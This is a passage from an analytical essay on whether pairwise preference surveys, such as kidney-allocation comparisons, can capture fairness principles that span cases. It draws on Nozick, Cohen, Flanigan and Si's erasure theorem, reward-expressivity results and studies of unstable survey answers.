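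Nozick argues that the new distribution must be just if the old one was. The spectators were entitled to their money, which would mean little if they could not spend it, and they all paid willingly. People who stayed at home still have their original shares. They had no claim on the spectators' money before the games, and Nozick asks how a transfer between two other parties could give them one.

Yet the new distribution no longer fits the pattern. Anyone who wants to preserve the pattern must either stop people from making such payments or keep taking the money back. Nozick concludes that no end-result or patterned principle can be maintained without continuous interference in people's lives. He allows that this may be slightly too strong, since some very weak patterns might survive free exchange. He conjectures that every pattern is either unstable in this way or already satisfied by the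 entitlement system, and he says a theorem would be better.

This conclusion is about liberty and has no bearing on what data can show. Even if a researcher knew for certain that every spectator was an egalitarian, the argument would be no stronger or weaker.

Nozick's Wilt Chamberlain example also does not carry over easily to decision rules. The spectators gave away their own money, whereas survey participants who choose between two patients do not own the kidney. Nozick treats goods that nobody has a prior claim to differently. If things fell from heaven like manna, he says, people who could not threaten each other or hold out for more might plausibly agree to maximise the smallest share. Food donated to a charity is closer to manna than wages are, though donors may attach conditions. Kidneys in an exchange are less like manna than donated food is, because patients arrive with willing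 donors whose kidneys they cannot use themselves.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's 1977 reply to Nozick is, of the many replies, the most relevant to local comparisons. Cohen denied that the people who stay at home are unaffected, because what they can do with their money depends partly on what others have, and a large fortune can bring power over other people. He added that a spectator can agree to pay 25 cents without agreeing that Chamberlain should be so rich. Nozick had anticipated part of this in a footnote, where he says that effects on other people's options do not matter for goods valued purely for themselves, and that envy creates no claim of justice.

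If Cohen is right, a million people can each approve a small transfer without any of them approving the total. Participants in the kidney survey were in a similar position, because their separate choices produced a large gap in matching rates that they were never asked about. They had even less say over the outcome than the spectators, who could see that Chamberlain was drawing a crowd.

Other replies concern how much interference a pattern needs. Vallentyne points out that guaranteeing enough yearly income for subsistence would seldom require large adjustments in a fairly rich society. He adds that enforcing an entitlement theory also interferes with people, since it involves threatening to punish anyone who uses another person's property without permission.

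Vallentyne also imagines a society where nobody has a right to more than 150 per cent of the average holding, and any excess belongs to the king. Every payment to Chamberlain is valid there, but the spectators can transfer only the limited rights they had, so the king still gets the excess. Free transfer is therefore compatible with a limit on total holdings.

Nozick's own theory includes a limit of this kind. If all but one of the water holes in a desert dry up, the owner of the remaining one may no longer charge whatever he likes, even though he did not cause the shortage. So under the entitlement theory, someone judging a sale of water has to know what has happened at the other water holes. Nozick never replied to the criticism of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*.

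### Small examples and whole societies

Later in the same chapter, in a section called "Macro and Micro", Nozick asks whether judgments about small situations are a fair test of a principle of justice, which bears more directly on preference data. He argues against John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defends the *difference principle*, under which inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. According to Nozick, Rawls holds that this principle applies only to the basic structure of society, so no small counterexample can refute it.

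Nozick had already suggested such a counterexample. A family that followed the difference principle would devote its resources to its least talented child and educate the other children only if they agreed to spend their lives improving that child's position. Hardly anyone would run a family this way, but Rawls can reply that he never meant the principle for families.

Nozick finds the reply too convenient. People have only weak confidence in their intuitions about a whole society, because they cannot keep track of everything relevant. They understand small situations much better. If correct principles apply universally, one that fails in a small case can't be correct. Someone who denies that they apply universally has to name a feature of the basic structure, absent from small cases, that justifies special principles. Nozick adds that several principles, each convincing in small cases, may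 have surprising results when a society has to satisfy all of them at once. He thinks people should sometimes give up their intuition about the whole society when that happens.

The only reason Nozick can find for excluding small cases is that they already involve entitlements, while Rawls's principles are supposed to apply at a deeper level. He answers that some entitlements do not seem shallow. Making the worst-off as well off as possible might require taking an eye from a sighted person and giving it to a blind person, and few people think their right to their own eyes comes from social institutions.

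Edward, in *Nozick’s “secret” macro-micro objection to Rawls*, also argues that Rawls can't easily use small cases against utilitarians and then refuse them as tests of his own principle. Rawls objects that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, and according to Edward this objection depends on small cases, such as the killing of one innocent person for the general good. Edward admits that the step about small cases is not very explicit in Nozick's text.

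Nozick makes a good case for small examples, but a local comparison is not a small example in his sense. The family example is small but complete, because the reader knows who the children are, what each would get and how the parents would treat them throughout their lives. A local comparison takes one decision out of its surroundings. The four-rule example with a and b is a proper small test, since it has only two people and two goods and anyone can see what each rule gives them. Someone who compares ab with aa is judging a whole distribution, which someone choosing between a and b in $x_1$ is not doing, because that question leaves out $x_2$.

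Nozick's demand for a relevant difference between large and small can also be met here, because a whole rule has totals that a single case cannot show. He comes close to allowing for this. When he asks how a part of society could satisfy the fundamental principles and still be unjust, he sets aside parts meant to counterbalance an injustice elsewhere. Fairness across cases depends largely on counterbalancing. For example, giving the first good to a is fair under ab because b gets the second.

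Nozick is also cautious about how much particular judgments can prove. Later in the book, he notes that philosophers of science often claim that infinitely many explanations fit any body of data, and he asks whether infinitely many moral principles might likewise fit any set of moral judgments. He doubts that anyone has proved either claim, but he sees no good reason to expect that only one principle will fit a large set of judgments. An analyst who infers a principle from a list of answers relies on that expectation.

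### Deleting and adding people

In the same section, Nozick describes two conditions that a principle of distribution may satisfy. Under the *deletion condition*, a just distribution remains just if some people disappear along with their holdings. He calls principles that violate this condition *organic*. Under the *addition condition*, if two distributions among separate sets of people are both just, their combination is also just. For example, if holdings are just on Earth and on a distant planet, they are just across both. He calls principles that violate this condition *nonaggregative*.

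The difference principle is organic. Suppose the only options for three people are (1, 5, 20) and (1, 8, 12). The first person gets 1 either way, so the difference principle permits both. If we delete the first person, the second becomes the worst-off and could have 8, so (5, 20) is no longer just.

A principle that makes shares proportional to some trait satisfies the deletion condition, because removing people does not change the ratios among the rest. But it violates the addition condition. Suppose two people on Earth have scores of 2 and 4 on the trait and shares of 2 and 4, while two people on the other planet have scores of 1 and 2 and shares of 4 and 8. Shares are proportional to scores in each place, but a score of 2 brings 2 units on Earth and 8 on the other planet. The entitlement theory satisfies both conditions, since each person's title to their holdings is separate from everyone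 else's.

Deletion resembles person separability, the condition that the ranking of two distributions does not depend on people who fare the same in both. Leximin satisfies this condition. It breaks the tie above by comparing the second-lowest shares, so it selects (1, 8, 12), and it still selects (8, 12) after the first person leaves. Under any ranking that satisfies person separability, the choice stays the same when such a person leaves, as long as their departure does not create new options for the others.

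The conditions are not equivalent, though. Person separability applies to how two distributions are ranked, while Nozick's conditions apply to whether a single distribution is just. Suppose a distribution counts as just only if its Gini index is zero. This principle satisfies the deletion condition, because equal shares remain equal when people leave. Yet rankings by the Gini index violate person separability, as the example of the neighbour showed.

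Nozick's addition condition has an obvious version for cases, though neither of his conditions mentions them. It says that if the output in each of two cases is acceptable when that case is taken alone, the pair of outputs is acceptable too. Egalitarianism violates this version. If $x_1$ were the only case, giving the good to a would be as good as any other choice, because someone must go without. The same is true of $x_2$. Together, the two choices give aa, which is tied for worst.

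Nozick discusses a similar step when he asks whether the legitimacy of two facts together needs an explanation beyond the separate ones for each. If it does, he says, only a patterned principle could supply it. He thinks a compelling argument for this requirement is unlikely, and compares a world where every pair of facts needs a unified explanation to the world as a paranoid person might see it. An egalitarian need only claim that two gifts to a, each acceptable alone, can be unfair together when b gets nothing.

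### What a local comparison leaves out

Although an entitlement theorist judges holdings step by step, local comparisons are poorly suited to revealing the theory if they omit the history. Suppose a rule gives an apple tree to a or b on Monday, and on Tuesday it gives the tree's apples to a or b. According to an entitlement theorist, the apples belong to whoever got the tree, so rules aa and bb are right, and ab and ba are wrong. No score model can rank the rules this way if the Tuesday question doesn't mention the tree, because the combined score of aa and bb must then equal that of ab and ba. For the same reason, no such model can produce the egalitarian ranking, which favours ab and ba.

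Stating who owns the tree solves the problem for the entitlement theorist. If a owns the tree, there is one right answer to who should get the apples, whatever the rule does in other cases. The same is true if b owns it. Scoring the owner 1 and the other person 0 is then enough. The formal model of Flanigan and Si can handle this if each case specifies who owns the tree.

In his discussion of Rawls, Nozick illustrates what happens when people do not know the history. A group of students who have taken exams but not seen their grades must agree on how to divide the total marks they earned among themselves. Nozick expects them to choose equal marks. He then compares two other principles, one that gives each student the grade they earned and one that reverses the list, so that the student who earned the least gets the highest grade. Students who care only about their own marks, and know nothing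 about how they did, have no reason to prefer one principle to the other.

Survey participants can face a similar lack of information, although they are not choosing for themselves. If a question about two patients omits the fact that one of them was promised the kidney, a participant who believes in keeping promises cannot apply that belief. That person's answers may look the same as those of someone who thinks promises do not matter.

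Even when a question includes past totals, they do not show how those totals came about. In the food-donation study, participants could see how many donations each organisation had received in the past three months. A low number might mean that dispatchers had overlooked the organisation or that it had turned food away. An egalitarian might treat these two cases alike, but someone who cares about how the shortfall arose would not.

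A full account of how one kidney became available is not enough to determine how many kidneys each group of patients will receive over the year. Proportionality depends on those numbers, which depend on what the rule does in all the other cases.

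## When one person's comparisons carry no trace of fairness

Someone choosing between a and b in $x_1$ has to answer without knowing who gets the good in $x_2$. An egalitarian would want to know, because the better choice depends on it. In their main theorem, Flanigan and Si prove that when a person answers without this information, some principles leave nothing in the data that an analyst could tell apart from noise. The result relies on certain assumptions about how people form their answers, and it holds even if the person answers each question an unlimited number of times.

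### From principles to an answer

The model builds an answer in steps, starting with one priority, one question and one background rule $F$. These determine the gain $\Delta^F(a,b;x)$, the same quantity as in the test for case separability. The question does not specify $F$, so the model next computes the gain for every possible rule.

The table gives the gains from choosing a over b in the first case. The first two columns use the four-rule example, with targets of ½ each for proportionality. The equal-treatment column uses the example with a's counterpart a′. Each row covers two of the four background rules, because the rule's original output in the first case does not affect the gains.

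| Who gets the good in the other case | Egalitarianism | Proportionality | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | +1 | +½ | −1 |
| a (or a′) | −1 | −½ | +1 |

So egalitarianism yields the list +1, +1, −1, −1, which the person has to reduce to one number. Flanigan and Si do not claim to know how people do this, and they allow any method $\phi$ that meets two conditions. If every gain on the list is the same number, the result must be that number. The order of the list must not matter, so a background rule can't count for more because it seems more likely or comes to mind more easily. The average, the largest gain and the smallest gain all meet both conditions.

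The person applies the method once to the gains of a over b and once to the gains of b over a. For priority $j$, call the results $g_j^+$ and $g_j^-$. Only positive results count as evidence, and each priority counts in proportion to its weight $\omega_j$:

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(g_j^+, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(g_j^-, 0).$$

The balance of evidence for a is $\kappa = s^+ - s^-$. If the person must pick one of the two, the chance of picking a is $h(\beta\kappa)$, where $h$ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. $\beta$ measures how consistently the person follows the evidence. If the balance slightly favours a, the person almost always picks a when $\beta$ is very high, but picks nearly at random when $\beta$ is very low.

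### Why the principle cancels

A priority is *inseparable* at a question if one output is better under some background rule and the other output is better under another. It is *perfectly inseparable* if, for some positive number $\delta$, the gain is $+\delta$ under half of the background rules and $-\delta$ under the other half. Every column of the table meets the stricter definition, with $\delta$ equal to 1, ½ and 1. The question about the second case gives the same pattern, so in these examples all three principles are perfectly inseparable at every question.

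One person has at least one perfectly inseparable priority, along with some others. A second person has only the others, with their weights scaled up to add to 1. By the theorem, the two answer every local comparison with the same frequencies once $\beta$ is adjusted for one of them.

To prove it, take a perfectly inseparable priority with weight $\omega^*$. Asking about b over a, rather than a over b, reverses the sign of every gain. The list of gains has equally many entries of $+\delta$ and $-\delta$, so the reversal only changes their order. Since $\phi$ ignores order, $g^+ = g^-$. The priority therefore adds the same amount to $s^+$ and $s^-$, and drops out of $\kappa$.

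What remains is the evidence from the other priorities. Their weights add up to $1 - \omega^*$ in the first person and to 1 in the second, but their proportions are the same. If $\kappa'$ is the second person's balance of evidence, then

$$\kappa = (1-\omega^*)\,\kappa' \qquad\text{and so}\qquad h(\beta\kappa) = h(\beta'\kappa') \quad\text{with}\quad \beta' = (1-\omega^*)\beta.$$

The factor $1-\omega^*$ is the same for every question, so a change in $\beta$ can absorb all of it. If there are several perfectly inseparable priorities, repeating the argument removes them one at a time.

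The method $\phi$ can describe different states of mind. An egalitarian who averages the gains gets 0 in both directions and favours neither recipient. One who looks at the largest gain gets +1 in both directions and feels strongly drawn to each recipient. One who looks at the smallest gain gets −1 in both directions, which counts as no evidence. In a forced choice, egalitarianism doesn't decide the choice for any of them.

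Suppose a is a relative of the respondent. The respondent gives weight 0.9 to egalitarianism and 0.1 to helping family. The family priority is scored by how often a gets the good, so choosing a gains ½ whatever the background rule. The balance of evidence is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. With $\beta = 40$ and the logistic curve, the respondent picks a about 88 per cent of the time. Someone who cares only about family has a balance of 0.5, and with $\beta = 4$ also picks a about 88 per cent of the time.

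The egalitarian weight therefore affects the choices, but its effect looks like inconsistency. An analyst who knew that both people had $\beta = 40$ could tell them apart, because the second would almost always pick a. But the analyst cannot learn $\beta$ from choices alone, since they determine only the product of $\beta$ and the evidence.

### What a learner concludes

If the person's remaining priorities are all perfectly separable, a score model fits the answers exactly, and a learner that assumes separability, such as ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting by maximum likelihood, will return one. The designer would see no sign of a problem in the fit, because the model predicts new answers as well as any model could. If some remaining priority is inseparable, but not perfectly so, the scores may fit badly, and the designer could at least tell from this that something is wrong with the model.

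The second corollary covers every learner restricted to local comparisons, including one that knows the formulas for all of the person's priorities. The answers are compatible with any weight on the perfectly inseparable priority from 0 up to, but not including, 1. At exactly 1, no other priority affects the choice, so the person picks a and b equally often. A pure egalitarian in the four-rule example therefore answers like someone clicking at random. A second answer from each voter solved the pooled-data problem that Ge and colleagues studied, but here the weight stays hidden however many answers one person gives.

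Flanigan and Si measure *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen rule is than the best rule by the person's true priorities. They score each rule by adding up its utilities using the person's weights, but they do not claim that the person would like the highest-scoring rule most. For the respondent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, rules ab and ba each score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95. Rule aa scores 0.1, all of it from the family priority, and bb scores 0.

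The learner sees a respondent who usually picks a in both cases, so it chooses aa. Its regret is 0.85, where the worst possible rule has 0.95. (The main text of the paper gives a slightly lower regret for the worst rule, but the derivation in the appendix gives this figure.)

The respondent would have been better off if the designer had skipped the survey and picked one of the four rules at random. The table shows how this depends on the weights. The learner picks aa in every row.

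| Weight on family | Value of aa | Value of ab or ba | Regret of aa | Average regret of a random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |

Rule aa is the right choice only if family has at least two-thirds of the weight. If it has less than half, a random rule does better on average. Regret rises as the person becomes more egalitarian, approaching 1 as the family weight approaches 0, because the comparisons reflect only the family preference, however small it is.

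### How exact the balance must be

Flanigan and Si show perfect inseparability only for examples they constructed. Their Proposition 3.1 is broader and covers egalitarianism with three or more recipients, but it shows only that the better output depends on the background rule at every question, not that the gains balance.

But the proof of the theorem uses less than the definition of perfect inseparability. It needs the list of gains to contain the same numbers after every sign is reversed, and the gains do not all have to be the same size. Take three recipients, a, b and c, and one kind of good, with each pair equally likely to compete for it. For the question about a and b, the background rule settles who wins when a meets c and when b meets c:

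| a against c | b against c | Egalitarian gain from choosing a over b |
|---|---|---|
| a wins | b wins | 0 |
| a wins | c wins | −⅔ |
| c wins | b wins | +⅔ |
| c wins | c wins | 0 |

Because of the zeros, egalitarianism is not perfectly inseparable here. It still cancels, because reversing the signs gives back the same list.

This result follows from symmetry. If a and b meet the same rivals equally often and benefit equally from each good, exchanging them throughout any background rule produces a new rule with the same egalitarian score. Choosing a under the original rule is then worth exactly what choosing b is worth under the new one, so any gain from choosing a over b under one rule equals the loss from doing so under the other. The argument holds for any number of recipients and goods, and for leximin, the Gini index, proportionality with equal targets, and any other principle that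 is impartial between a and b. This makes the theorem less surprising, since an impartial principle gives no reason to choose one person over another when nothing distinguishes them.

Real recipients usually differ, and then the gains may not balance. Suppose a values the first good at 3 and the second at 1, while b values them the other way round. The egalitarian formula gives 3 to ab, 1 to ba and 0 to the other two rules. Choosing a over b in $x_1$ raises this value by 3 if b gets the second good and lowers it by 1 if a does. Someone who averages these two changes leans towards a in $x_1$ and, by the same reasoning, towards b in $x_2$. A score model would then learn ab, which is the best rule. Egalitarianism can therefore leave a helpful trace in the comparisons, though in other tasks uneven gains produce a misleading signal.

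### Which background people have in mind

The most questionable assumption about respondents is that order must not matter. It requires people to treat two background rules alike, one that gives everything to *a* and one that shares things out, even if they think one rule is far more likely than the other.

Suppose the respondent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 assumes there is a 70 per cent chance that b will get the other good. The average egalitarian gain from choosing a is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and no longer cancels. But if the respondent makes the same assumption in both questions, both answers lean towards a. The learner then picks aa again, even though the respondent's egalitarian reason for choosing a was that b would probably get the other good.

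Erasure in the strict sense fails here, but the comparisons still lead to the wrong rule. The second corollary also weakens, but only if the analyst knows what the respondent assumed and the assumption differs between the two questions. If it is the same in both, the evidence is equally strong in each, whatever the weights. If the respondent assumes 70 per cent in the first question and 50 per cent in the second, the balances are 0.41 and 0.05, whereas they would be equal for someone who cares only about family. An analyst who knew the two percentages could work out the weight from the ratio of the balances.

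Some evidence suggests that people respond to a particular background when they can see one. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that people training a software agent by rewarding its actions tended to give rewards that depended on its entire policy, not just its current action. Survey respondents who see isolated pairs of patients cannot observe a policy in this way.

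Other people may not think about the background at all. Exley and Kessler (2018), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, ran experiments in which more than 3,300 people made some 81,000 decisions about payoffs with several components. In the simplest setting, the components were small tokens worth one cent and large tokens worth two (values given in the published version, Exley and Kessler, 2024). Many participants tried to be fair within one component and ignored the total, even though it was easy to work out. This was 63 to 83 per cent as common as equalising the totals. Participants' choices also depended on which component the question used.

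These experiments were not about decision rules, so they bear on the theorem only indirectly. Someone who thinks about fairness one good at a time still has no fairness reason to choose a or b, because the good cannot be split. Erasure therefore still holds, for a simpler reason than the one in the proof. The reversals raise a separate problem for analysts, because some people may not give fairness a stable weight across cases.

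Flanigan and Si also assume that people combine the gains within each priority before weighing the priorities against each other. The order makes no difference for someone who averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. They leave other methods to future work.

### Answers other than a or b

The theorem also assumes that people must choose. Flanigan and Si found at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews they reviewed from the 2025 kidney study. If people may say "I can't choose", how the result changes depends on $\phi$.

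If the same respondent looks at the largest gains, the evidence is 0.95 for a and 0.90 for b. For someone who cares only about family, it is 0.5 for a and 0 for b. The first person might well report conflict and the second would not, so their answers now differ. Reported conflict shows that the respondent has strong reasons for both options, but equal treatment or any other perfectly inseparable priority could produce the same answer.

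If the respondent averages, the evidence is 0.05 for a and nothing for b, so they will probably report indifference. An analyst can't distinguish this respondent from a family-only respondent who needs ten times as much evidence before expressing a preference.

The model's rules are deterministic, so each case always leads to the same output. If a fair coin toss is allowed as a third output, a question that offers only a and b remains as uninformative as before, because the cases where a toss settles the other case add only zeros to the egalitarian list. But a question that includes the toss as an option can be informative if egalitarianism is about expected benefits. The egalitarian gain from choosing the toss over a is +½ if a gets the other good, −½ if b does, and +½ if a toss decides it.

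The three gains average one-sixth in favour of the toss. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that outweighs the family priority, so the learned rule tosses a coin in both cases. This rule has a value of 0.95, the same as ab. For a person who cares about who ends up with the goods, the last of the three gains is 0, so the average is zero and the learner chooses aa again.

### The failure that does not depend on respondents

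The discussion so far concerns what we can learn from people's answers. But however people answer, no score model can rank the four rules as egalitarianism does, because this follows from the algebra alone. Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by maximising a numerical reward, has produced the same kind of result. A policy chooses an action in each state, much as a decision rule chooses an output in each case, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action corresponds to a per-case score.

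Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, and so four policies. Any reward that makes three of them tie for best makes the fourth tie as well, even if the designer considers it the only bad one. Similarly, in the four-rule example, no scores can make ab and ba the only best rules. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but a designer would already need to know which policies are acceptable to use it.

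*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the result to policies that choose at random. It considers a system with several reward functions, which could stand for the benefits of several people. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can rank all policies as a combined objective does only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Ranking policies by their lowest reward does not meet this condition unless the same reward is lowest, or tied for lowest, under every policy. For decision rules, this exception arises when one person is worst off, or tied for worst off, whatever the rule does. Egalitarianism then ranks rules by that person's benefit alone, which is an ordinary per-case score.

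## When fairness judgments are misread as favouring one recipient

A fairness principle doesn't affect people's answers to local comparisons when its gains balance exactly. If the gains are slightly uneven, it does, but a score model can only represent the effect as a higher score for one recipient. The learned rule may then give that recipient far more than the respondent wanted.

### A target of 55 per cent

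Flanigan and Si show this with proportionality. Take the four-rule example again, and suppose the respondent's only priority is that a should get 55 per cent of the goods and b 45 per cent. (Flanigan and Si leave the size of the tilt open, and these targets are one instance.) Since b gets whatever a does not, the proportionality formula reduces to

$$u_{\text{prop}}(F) = -2\,(p_a - 0.55)^2,$$

where $p_a$ is a's share under the rule.

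| Rule | a's share | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | −0.405 | 0.4 |
| ab or ba | ½ | −0.005 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | −0.605 | 0.6 |

With only two goods, no rule can hit the target exactly, but ab and ba come close. Now ask the respondent who should get the good in $x_1$. If b gets the other good, choosing a over b gains 0.6. If a gets the other good, choosing a loses 0.4. Someone who averages the two leans towards a by 0.1. Someone who looks at the largest gain on each side finds 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b, and also leans towards a. The question about $x_2$ gives the same numbers, so the respondent favours a both times. (Someone who looks only at the smallest gains finds no evidence for either recipient and picks at random. Flanigan and Si exclude this method with an extra condition.)

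If the respondent averages, and $\beta = 20$ with the logistic curve, they pick option $a$ about 88 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the earlier respondent who cared only about family. The learner therefore cannot tell the two apart and chooses rule $aa$ for both. For the respondent who wanted a 55–45 split, the regret is 0.4, compared with an average of 0.25 from picking one of the four rules at random.

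The learner always picks the highest-scoring output, so even the slightest lean towards a results in a receiving everything. If a's target were 50.1 per cent, the same respondent would pick a only about 51 per cent of the time. Given enough answers, the learner would still detect the lean and choose aa, with a regret of 0.498. The regret shrinks as a's target rises and reaches zero at 75 per cent, where aa is as good as an even split.

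Adding more cases doesn't help. Suppose there are twenty equally common goods, so that a should get eleven. A respondent who averages over background rules still leans towards a in every question, and the learned rule gives a all twenty, with a regret of 0.405. Tossing a coin for each good would have an average regret of only 0.03, because it would usually split the goods fairly evenly.

Flanigan and Si suggest telling the learner in advance which principles the respondent holds, so that it can use them to interpret the answers. That would solve the problem if the learner knew that proportionality was the respondent's only principle. But the respondent might also simply prefer a. Each motive would strengthen the lean towards a by the same amount in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, so even unlimited answers to the two questions would not reveal how much weight each motive has.

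### An egalitarian who imagines the rest of the rule

Respondents may also assume a particular background rule, as did the one who thought b would probably get the other good. Flanigan and Si do not analyse this possibility, but its consequences follow from their egalitarian formula.

Suppose a pure egalitarian answers each question imagining that the other good went to b. They pick a both times, so the fitted rule is aa, which gives both goods to a and has an egalitarian value of zero.

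The result depends on which rule the respondent has in mind:

| Rule the egalitarian imagines | Answer in $x_1$ | Answer in $x_2$ | Learned rule | Egalitarian value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | b | b | bb | 0 |
| ab | a | b | ab | 1 |
| ba | b | a | ba | 1 |
| bb | a | a | aa | 0 |

If a respondent imagines a fair rule, the learner recovers that rule. But a respondent who imagines an unfair rule corrects it in each answer, assuming that everything else stays the same. The learner then applies these corrections together and produces a rule that is unfair in the opposite direction.

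This could easily happen when people already have a view of how the current system works. Suppose it gives eight of twenty goods to a and twelve to b, and an egalitarian who knows this is asked about each good separately. If the good now goes to b, moving it to a would improve the split from 8–12 to 9–11, so the egalitarian answers a. If it already goes to a, moving it to b would make the split 7–13, so the egalitarian again answers a. The learned rule therefore gives all twenty goods to a, and the egalitarian value falls from 0.8 to 0, even though moving two goods from b to a would have satisfied the respondent.

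Nothing in the data would alert the designer. All twenty answers agree, and a score model can predict every one of them.

### When no scores fit

Some misreadings show up as a poor fit. A single case with only two permitted outputs can't produce a poor fit, because some pair of scores always reproduces how often the respondent picks each one. A poor fit is possible when one case has three or more outputs, or when the model uses the same score for a patient in several questions, as the kidney models do. Flanigan and Si note in a footnote that inseparable priorities can then produce cycles, or score gaps of incompatible sizes. They give no example, but one is easy to construct.

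Suppose a, b and c take turns receiving a good, in that order. Giving today's good to whoever comes after yesterday's recipient is best and scores 2. Giving it to yesterday's recipient again is worst and scores 0, and giving it to the remaining person scores 1.

| Yesterday's recipient | Value of choosing a today | Value of choosing b today | Value of choosing c today |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
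| b | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The question leaves out who got yesterday's good. Choosing a over b loses 2 in the first row and gains 1 in each of the others. A respondent who goes by the median, which satisfies both of Flanigan and Si's conditions, therefore favours a over b. The same calculation favours b over c, and c over a. Although the respondent applies the same principle each time, no scores can fit these answers, because a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a.

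The score gaps implied by someone's choices can be incompatible even when their preferences don't form a cycle. In the Bradley–Terry model, picking a over b 73 per cent of the time implies a gap of about 1 between their scores $V$. If the same person also picks b over c 73 per cent of the time, the gap between a and c must be about 2, so they should pick a over c 88 per cent of the time. If they do so only 73 per cent of the time, the model cannot fit all three frequencies. Choosing by the median can also produce this pattern, since medians do not add up in the way the model requires.

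Suppose a person compares outputs by averaging over background rules. Let $V(x,y)$ be the average value of all rules after their output in $x has been changed to $y$. The average gain from choosing $y$ over $y'$ is then $V(x,y) - V(x,y')$. These gains add up across comparisons, so the person's answers always look like those of a score model, whatever their principles are. In the turn-taking example, the averages are all equal, so the person answers at random.

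A good fit is therefore no evidence that people lack across-case principles. Nor does a poor fit prove that they have them, because people may instead be simplifying their decisions, an explanation that *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* highlights. In the 2025 kidney interviews, some participants considered only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. Others counted the features favouring each patient and chose the patient with more.

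Counting features can produce a cycle without any concern for fairness across cases. Consider three patients:

| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| L | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| M | 1 | 15 | 2 |

K beats L on dependents and years of life, L beats M on dependents and waiting time, and M beats K on years of life and waiting time. A person who counts features will choose K over L, L over M and M over K, even if they know exactly how the system treats everyone else. The dependents shortcut is less of a problem. A model that gives each extra dependent the same weight won't capture it, but a more flexible score model can give one score to patients with dependents and another to patients without.

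### Unstable answers in the kidney surveys

People do give inconsistent answers to these questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose between two hypothetical kidney patients in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. Eight features described each patient, including dependents, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. The researchers randomised the order of the features and the position of the patients so that participants would not recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

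On average, these participants changed their answer to a repeated question around 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Their answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and much less stable when the features were evenly divided. An earlier, smaller kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues used a similar design with fewer than 50 people.

Ordinary noise explains much of this inconsistency. Any score model predicts that people will waver more when two options have similar scores, and picking the same patient 80 per cent of the time is consistent with a Bradley–Terry model. But noise around fixed scores does not explain why, when Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session, the models for a given participant agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants seem to have used fewer features over time, while others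 varied with no clear direction. Simple models trained on these answers also had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones.

A designer would want to follow a real change of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness. Keswani and colleagues stress that choices alone do not show which has occurred, or whether the earlier or later answer deserves more weight.

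Across-case fairness could also be contributing, but these data cannot show it. Someone who would pick one patient 95 per cent of the time based on the patients' features would do so only about 81 per cent of the time if they gave half their weight to a principle that cancels out. Shifting assumptions about who has gone without could also make a person reverse an answer. Participants are less likely to have deliberately balanced their answers between the repeats, because they would have had to recognise the same pair among 60. They could still have tried to balance broader groups, such as parents and people without children.

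A better test would show people the same pair several times and vary what they know about earlier allocations. If someone chooses one patient after hearing that similar patients have received few kidneys, and the other after hearing that they have received many, noise is a poor explanation. A person who changes their mind or counts features should not respond systematically to that information. Participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues were not told about earlier allocations, so their reversals cannot show which explanation is right.

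Flanigan and Si coded the 20 interview transcripts, each covering three comparisons, by hand and with a language model. They looked for hedging, back-and-forth weighing, statements that a choice was hard, mid-sentence changes of mind and discomfort at having to choose. Eight participants showed signs of indecision on at least two comparisons.

Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign of difficulty, but this is less striking than it sounds because the hedging category includes common phrases such as "I guess" and "probably". Some of the difficulty was clearly real. One participant, choosing between a patient who had a dependent and would gain ten years of life and a patient who had no dependents and would gain twenty, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The participant was worried about what ten years would mean for a child, which is a fact about one of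 the two patients being compared. People can find a comparison agonising without thinking about the rest of the rule.

### Letting people say they are undecided

If people are often torn, a designer could let them say so. Flanigan and Si tested this with simulated respondents, who chose between candidates described by five features. Each respondent gave the features different weights, which a learning algorithm estimated by selecting questions whose answers were expected to be informative.

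The first simulation examined what happens when undecided respondents must choose anyway. Some artificial respondents tossed a coin, some went by the feature most important to them among those that favoured one candidate, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The learner assumed that they all followed the standard Bradley–Terry model.

| How undecided respondents chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
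|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.5% | 21% |
| Most important decisive feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are percentages of the gap between the best and worst available choices. The learned rules did well on average, but in the worst case the preference for similar candidates caused a loss of more than a third of that gap.

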